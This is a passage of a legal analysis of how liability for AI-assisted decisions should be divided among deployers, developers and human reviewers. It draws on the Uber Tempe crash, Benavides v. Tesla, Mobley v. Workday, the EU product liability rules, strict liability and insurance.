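| **Time** | Reviews too short to read the file, and growing backlogs | A staffing plan based on a trial, with reserves for busy months |
| **Information** | A screen without the notes, or a log showing that nobody opened them | A log showing that the reviewer read the relevant page |
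| **Authority** | Agreement targets, poor appraisals for dissent, blocked overrides | Overrides that took effect, including some by this reviewer |
| **Effectiveness** | Low catch rates or warnings that managers ignored | Targets set before launch, results that met them, and the cost of false overrides |
| **Causation** | High catch rates for this type of error under better conditions | Tests in which well-equipped reviewers missed it too, and evidence that the tumour was already untreatable |

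In Europe, a claimant may be able to get some of this evidence before suing. The Uber and Ola drivers used their right under the GDPR to ask how automated decisions about them were made. The right covers the claimant's own data and the logic of the decision, so it is unlikely to include the reviewers' appraisals or the insurer's test results.

In American federal courts, a claimant generally cannot use an improvement the insurer made to its review after the harm to prove negligence, though it can be evidence that the improvement was feasible if the insurer denies that. An insurer worried about seeming to admit fault can therefore put the patient's notes on the screen the week after the refusal without giving the patient proof of breach. If it doesn't change the screen and wrongly refuses another scan for the same reason, the next patient can use the first case to show that the insurer knew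 about the risk.

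## Dividing responsibility between deployer, developer and reviewer

The patient with the refused scan could try to sue the insurer that used the system, the company that built it, or the reviewer who signed the refusal. Htin's first pillar targets the insurer, as the deployer. A deployer decides how many cases reviewers handle, what training they get and whether disagreeing with the AI harms their careers. But it often cannot see how the system works or change it, so it might be held responsible for mistakes it could not have prevented.

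### Who controls the causes

The EU's AI Act makes developers help reviewers stay aware of automation bias, but does not expressly ask the same of deployers. Laux and Ruschemeier compare this split with psychologists' findings on what causes the bias:

| Cause | Who mainly controls it |
|---|---|
| Design of the system and its screen | Developer |
| Instructions and warnings | Developer |
| Workload and working environment | Deployer |
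| Selection and training of reviewers | Deployer |
| Reviewers' tiredness and conscientiousness | Neither fully, though the deployer sets shifts and hires staff |

Laux and Ruschemeier therefore argue that courts should read the deployer's duty to provide "necessary" training and support as covering the causes that the deployer controls. This reading is plausible, but the act does not state it, and they accept that it is unclear how to separate a developer's breach from a deployer's. They add that the act may give developers an incentive to make reviewers disagree too often, since the deployer and the people affected would bear the consequences of false overrides.

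In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for placing liability on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Htin applies this idea to developers, arguing that making a model interpretable once costs far less than the oversight every user would otherwise need. Htin labels the users' total oversight cost P × L, but in the Hand formula that is the expected harm. Calabresi's test compares what each party would spend to prevent the same harm, and Htin gives no figures for developers or users.

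Suppose a developer sells a tumour detector to 200 hospitals. Linking each finding to the patient's earlier scans would cost the developer $400,000. Each hospital could instead build its own link for $15,000, but that would cost $3 million in total, so the developer should do it. But only a hospital can give its radiologists more time per scan or stop ranking them by speed. Calabresi's principle therefore supports a duty on deployers to take some precautions and on developers to take others.

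The duty belongs with the deployer, as long as it covers only steps the deployer can take. A deployer that cannot change the system can still test its reviewers on it, restrict its use, or stop using it. A small clinic with only one possible supplier has fewer choices, and a court should not expect it to redesign the product. But the court could expect the clinic to run a trial and, if its doctors missed nearly all the errors, to stop counting their review as a safeguard.

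### The Uber crash

Htin's main example of a reviewer who took the blame is the driver of the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. The official investigation, NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), found failures by the system, the driver and the company. (The NTSB is the US National Transportation Safety Board.)

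Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez was alone in the car, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving system. She was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| **About 6** | Vasquez looks down towards her phone |
| **5.6** | The system detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle |
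| **5.6 to 1.2** | The system keeps changing its classification and never correctly predicts her path |
| **1.2** | The system determines that a collision is imminent but holds back hard braking for one second |
| **About 1** | Vasquez looks up |
| **0.2** | The delay ends, but the system does not brake hard because braking can no longer prevent the collision |
| **0.02** | Vasquez starts to steer left |
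| **0** | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph |

Each time the system reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions. It also could not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its drivers to prepare for jaywalkers. The one-second delay was meant to prevent braking at false alarms and give the driver time to act.

Uber had also arranged for the Volvo's built-in emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other. Volvo simulated the crash 20 times with its braking on, varying how Herzberg moved. The car avoided her in 17 simulations and slowed to under 10 mph in the other three.

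An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start reacting in time to prevent the crash. Vasquez spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, once for 26.5 seconds straight, and her phone was streaming a television show throughout. Her lawyers later said she had been reading work messages on a second phone, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

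Uber filmed its drivers but rarely checked the recordings. It knew that some drivers broke its phone policy, because it had caught 18 of them in the ten or so months to February 2018. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings, and she had received a performance award at the end of 2017.

About five months before the crash, Uber had also stopped putting a second person in each car, which let it run more cars. That person had watched the system and recorded unusual events. Uber gave drivers a tablet to make the recording easier, but a driver working alone sometimes had to look away from the road to use it.

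The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and failure to deal with their complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's lax oversight of testing. These are not findings of legal fault, and federal law bars the use of NTSB reports in damages claims.

#### Who answered for it

Uber settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash (Meyer, 2019). The Yavapai County Attorney took the criminal case because the local prosecutor's office had previously worked with Uber. In a letter of March 2019, she found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company but did not explain why (Polk, 2019). She then returned the case to the local office, which charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. In July 2023, Vasquez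 pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame, but the prosecutor replied that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to watch the road.

Htin says that Vasquez became a "liability sponge" who took the blame for the design's failures. That fits the criminal case, but Uber settled the civil claim, and the NTSB criticised the company at length. Vasquez's conduct was also worse than a lapse of attention, since she chose to stream a show while supervising an experimental car. A duty on Uber would have made the company explain why it removed the second person and left the recordings unwatched, but it would not have excused Vasquez.

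Uber resumed testing nine months later, at no more than 25 mph, with two people in each car, live monitoring of the driver's attention and the Volvo's braking switched on. In Uber's simulation, the updated software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the crash. These precautions were therefore feasible for Uber. But Uber was both developer and deployer, and the family settled, so the case does not show how a court would divide fault between a developer and a deployer.

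### How a jury divided fault in Benavides v. Tesla

A Florida jury has divided fault for a fatal crash between Tesla and a driver who was meant to supervise its Autopilot driver-assistance system. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo when he dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and severely injured Dillon Angulo. Both were standing beside the SUV (Insurance Journal, 2026).

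Before *Benavides*, Tesla had won a trial over a fatal Autopilot crash in which the driver had been drinking. According to Marquette Law School, *Benavides* was the first such case in which the victim was a third party. Tesla again blamed the driver, but in August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and the driver, McGee, 67%. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensatory damages was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages.

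Tesla says it would owe at most $172 million even if the verdict stands, because the parties agreed before trial to limit punitive damages to three times compensatory damages. Michigan Public (2025) explains that the parties disagree about which compensatory damages count. Tesla counts only its own $43 million share, which would limit punitive damages to $129 million and bring its total to $172 million. The plaintiffs count the full $129 million in compensatory damages, which would raise the limit to $387 million and leave the punitive award unreduced.

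In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supported" it (Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed. Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the appeals court in July to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

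The plaintiffs argued that the car should have had three more features: a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to check that the driver was watching the road, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, objects that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash. McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features. The Chamber also warns that manufacturers will leave out useful safety technology if adding one feature makes them liable for not adding others.

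The point about the accelerator is a good answer on automatic braking but a weaker one on the other two features. Blocking Autopilot on that road or warning McGee earlier in the drive might have changed how he drove before he dropped the phone.

The claims in *Benavides* concern defective design and inadequate warnings, so the verdict does not establish Htin's duty. The case also involved no deployer between Tesla and McGee. But under this verdict, a supervisor's obvious carelessness does not automatically clear the company that relied on that supervision. A hospital could face the same argument if it knew that its radiologists had stopped checking an AI system's output.

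### What remains with the reviewer

Reviewers may fear being blamed more for rejecting correct AI advice than for missing something on their own. In 2025, Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested whether people assign blame this way by asking more than 1,300 American adults to act as jurors in the case of a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In some versions the AI had missed it too, and in others the AI had found it but the radiologist had disagreed.

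In the brain bleed case, about 73% of participants sided with the patient when the radiologist had rejected the AI's correct finding, compared with 50% when both had missed the bleed. The figures for lung cancer were about 79% and 64%. Participants read short summaries online and did not deliberate as a jury would. Even so, radiologists who heard about these results might accept doubtful AI findings to protect themselves, and more healthy patients would undergo needless tests. A record of the radiologist's reasons and the AI's usual error rate would help a real jury judge the disagreement more fairly.

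Employers normally have to pay for harm their employees carelessly cause at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. A patient can therefore sue a hospital over a radiologist's careless review without proving that the hospital managed its reviews badly. But if the radiologist had 15 seconds per scan and did as well as anyone could, the radiologist may not have been careless, and then that claim would fail. Under Htin's duty the patient could still sue, because the fault lies in the hospital's arrangements. The duty would also matter when a hospital sends its scans to an independent reading service, since employers are not usually liable for an independent contractor's carelessness.

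In principle, an employer that has paid damages for an employee's mistake can sometimes recover the money from the employee. In *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), a lorry driver had injured his father, who worked for the same company. The House of Lords let the company's insurers, suing in its name, recover the damages from the driver. British insurers later agreed not to bring such claims in ordinary cases. Deployers should promise in reviewers' contracts not to bring them either, except for deliberate wrongdoing. Otherwise, reviewers could have to pay for mistakes caused by workloads they did not choose.

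### Reaching the developer

Employers that use AI to screen applicants often buy it from a company the applicants have never dealt with. Derek Mobley sued one such company, Workday, in federal court in California after he applied unsuccessfully for more than a hundred jobs with employers that used its software. He alleged discrimination based on race, age and disability. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

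In July 2024, the court allowed Mobley to argue that Workday was the employers' agent and was therefore itself subject to the discrimination laws. He alleged that employers had handed Workday a traditional part of hiring, deciding which applicants to reject. In May 2025, the court let the age claim proceed as a collective action, which other applicants over 40 could join. Neither ruling decided whether Workday had discriminated.

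The agency argument is strongest when nobody at the employer reads the rejected applications. If a recruiter truly decides each application, the software only assists, so a developer has its own reason to want the employer's review to be real. The argument does not relieve the employer of responsibility. It also belongs to discrimination law, so a patient suing in negligence would need a different legal basis for a claim against the developer.

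#### Shares and contracts

Suppose a hospital's AI and its radiologist both miss a tumour, and a court sets damages at $1 million. It finds the hospital 60% at fault, including the radiologist's share, and the developer 40%. Some jurisdictions make each defendant pay only its own share, so the patient would lose $400,000 if the developer were bankrupt. Others let the patient collect the full amount from the hospital, which can then claim $400,000 from the developer.

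The contract between hospital and developer can change who ends up paying. If it caps the developer's liability to the hospital at $50,000, the hospital could bear $950,000 of a $1 million loss. The cap does not bind the patient, who never agreed to it. A hospital should therefore negotiate for the developer to cover harm from hidden defects and unannounced updates, and accept responsibility for its own staffing and training.

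Colorado's new act sets rules for dividing fault between developer and deployer in discrimination claims, and limits how far they can shift that liability by contract. This stops a large developer from using its standard terms to leave a small employer with all the liability. But the rules do not cover negligence claims, so the hospital and its supplier would have to rely on general Colorado law and their contract.

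### The EU's two directives

The EU planned one law for developers and another for people at fault in using AI, but adopted only the first. That law, the new Product Liability Directive, applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes the manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defect, even if the manufacturer wasn't careless.

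The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data, but not a refused loan or a lost job opportunity. A hospital that only uses an AI system is not its manufacturer, but could become one by substantially modifying it outside the original manufacturer's control. A careless review by the hospital does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient, though the manufacturer may be able to recover part of it from the hospital.

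Htin cites the directive as support for presuming developers negligent when nobody can explain a harm. But complexity alone does not trigger the directive's presumption, since the patient must also show that a defect or its link to the harm is likely. Liability under the directive also does not depend on negligence, so a developer cannot avoid it by proving that it followed a recognised risk-management process, though it could under Htin's second pillar.

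The withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have helped people who sued deployers for carelessness. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and could have presumed causation when a deployer failed to follow the instructions for use or to monitor the system. Without the directive, a patient who blames the hospital's review has to rely on national negligence law. It may therefore soon be easier in Europe to recover from the developer of a defective system than from a deployer that used a sound one badly.

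### The case for strict liability

The main alternative to Htin's proposal is strict liability, which applies whether or not anyone was careless. One attraction is that a court would not have to decide what good oversight looked like. The patient with the refused scan would have to prove that the refusal was wrong and caused harm, but not that a reviewer with another 12 minutes would have caught the error.

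The figures from the earlier Hand formula example show how this could work. The insurer's system makes 800 errors a month, each causing $2,000 of harm, and hurried reviewers leave 480 uncorrected. Extra time costs $120,000 and would leave 240. If the insurer had to pay for every error, it would choose the extra time without a court telling it to:

| Insurer's monthly cost under strict liability | Without extra time | With extra time |
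|---|---|---|
| **Every wronged patient recovers** | $960,000 | $600,000 |
| **One in ten recovers** | $96,000 | $168,000 |

The weakness, shown in the second row, is that leaving the errors uncorrected is cheaper for the insurer if most patients never claim. In this example, the extra time would save the insurer money only if more than a quarter of wronged patients recovered compensation. Negligence law has the same problem, probably to a greater degree, because fewer patients can prove their case.

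Strict liability is also less simple when the alleged defect is the oversight. Under one of the tests Florida courts use for defective products, the plaintiff has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. The arguments in *Benavides* about driver monitoring and blocked roads were largely about what good oversight required. A rule that made deployers pay for every wrong output would avoid that debate, but a court would still have to decide which outputs were wrong, which is much harder when a job applicant is rejected than when a tumour is missed.

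#### Htin's reply

Htin objects that strict liability would burden innovation, because developers would have to pay for rare harms they could not foresee and for every misuse by their customers. This could especially hurt open-source developers, who give their software away. A negligence rule, by contrast, protects those who take reasonable care.

This is partly right. If hospitals were strictly liable for mistakes made with AI but liable only for carelessness when doctors worked alone, some would stop using AI that helped their patients. But ordinary product liability requires a defect, so it does not make developers pay for every misuse. The EU directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. Somebody bears the cost of the rare harms under either rule, and under negligence that is the patient.

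Htin also argues that strict liability suits static products, while AI systems change after release, so the law should impose a continuing duty to monitor and repair them. The EU directive already covers much of this, because while a product is under its manufacturer's control, the manufacturer remains liable for defects caused by its updates and for failing to supply updates needed for safety. Changes after sale are therefore a poor reason to reject strict liability.

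Htin says that tort law has tended to start with strict liability for new technologies and move to negligence as people came to understand the risks. If so, the pattern supports strict liability for AI systems whose failures even their developers cannot explain. Htin's second pillar comes close to strict liability for unexplained harms.

A mix of strict liability and negligence seems better than either rule alone. Strict liability for the developer suits physical injuries caused by defects that the deployer could not have found, because the developer is best placed to prevent them and can spread the cost across its customers. A negligence rule suits harm caused by the deployer's poor staffing, training or supervision, because a court can judge those choices from the deployer's records.

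### What insurance can and cannot do

Under either rule, many deployers would insure against having to pay damages. Htin expects liability insurers to improve safety by charging careful companies less, and by collecting data on failures that individual companies might miss or hide. A company deciding whether to adopt a precaution will compare its cost with the resulting reduction in the premium, rather than with the whole premium, as Htin says.

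Suppose a hospital's expected liability for missed tumours is $300,000 a year, and a second radiologist for difficult scans would cost $100,000 and halve that liability. The precaution is worth taking, but if the liability insurer cuts the premium by only $40,000, the hospital saves money by not taking it. The insurer will offer a larger cut only if it believes the risk has fallen, and results from seeded error tests could persuade it. If the insurer relied on a form with a question about whether there is a human in the loop, it would give the same discount to a hospital whose radiologists catch no errors.

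Insurers also need to predict what they will have to pay. The American Property Casualty Insurance Association, whose members write nearly 63% of American property and casualty insurance, joined the Chamber's brief for Tesla, complaining of "astronomical and unpredictable liability". Insurers that find a risk hard to price may exclude it instead of rewarding precautions. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American policies, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

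A hospital should check whether its insurance policy covers harm from AI advice that a doctor accepted, and whether it pays for the doctor's own legal defence. Some American states do not allow insurance to cover punitive damages for a company's own misconduct. Insurance also cannot take on a criminal sentence, such as Vasquez's probation.
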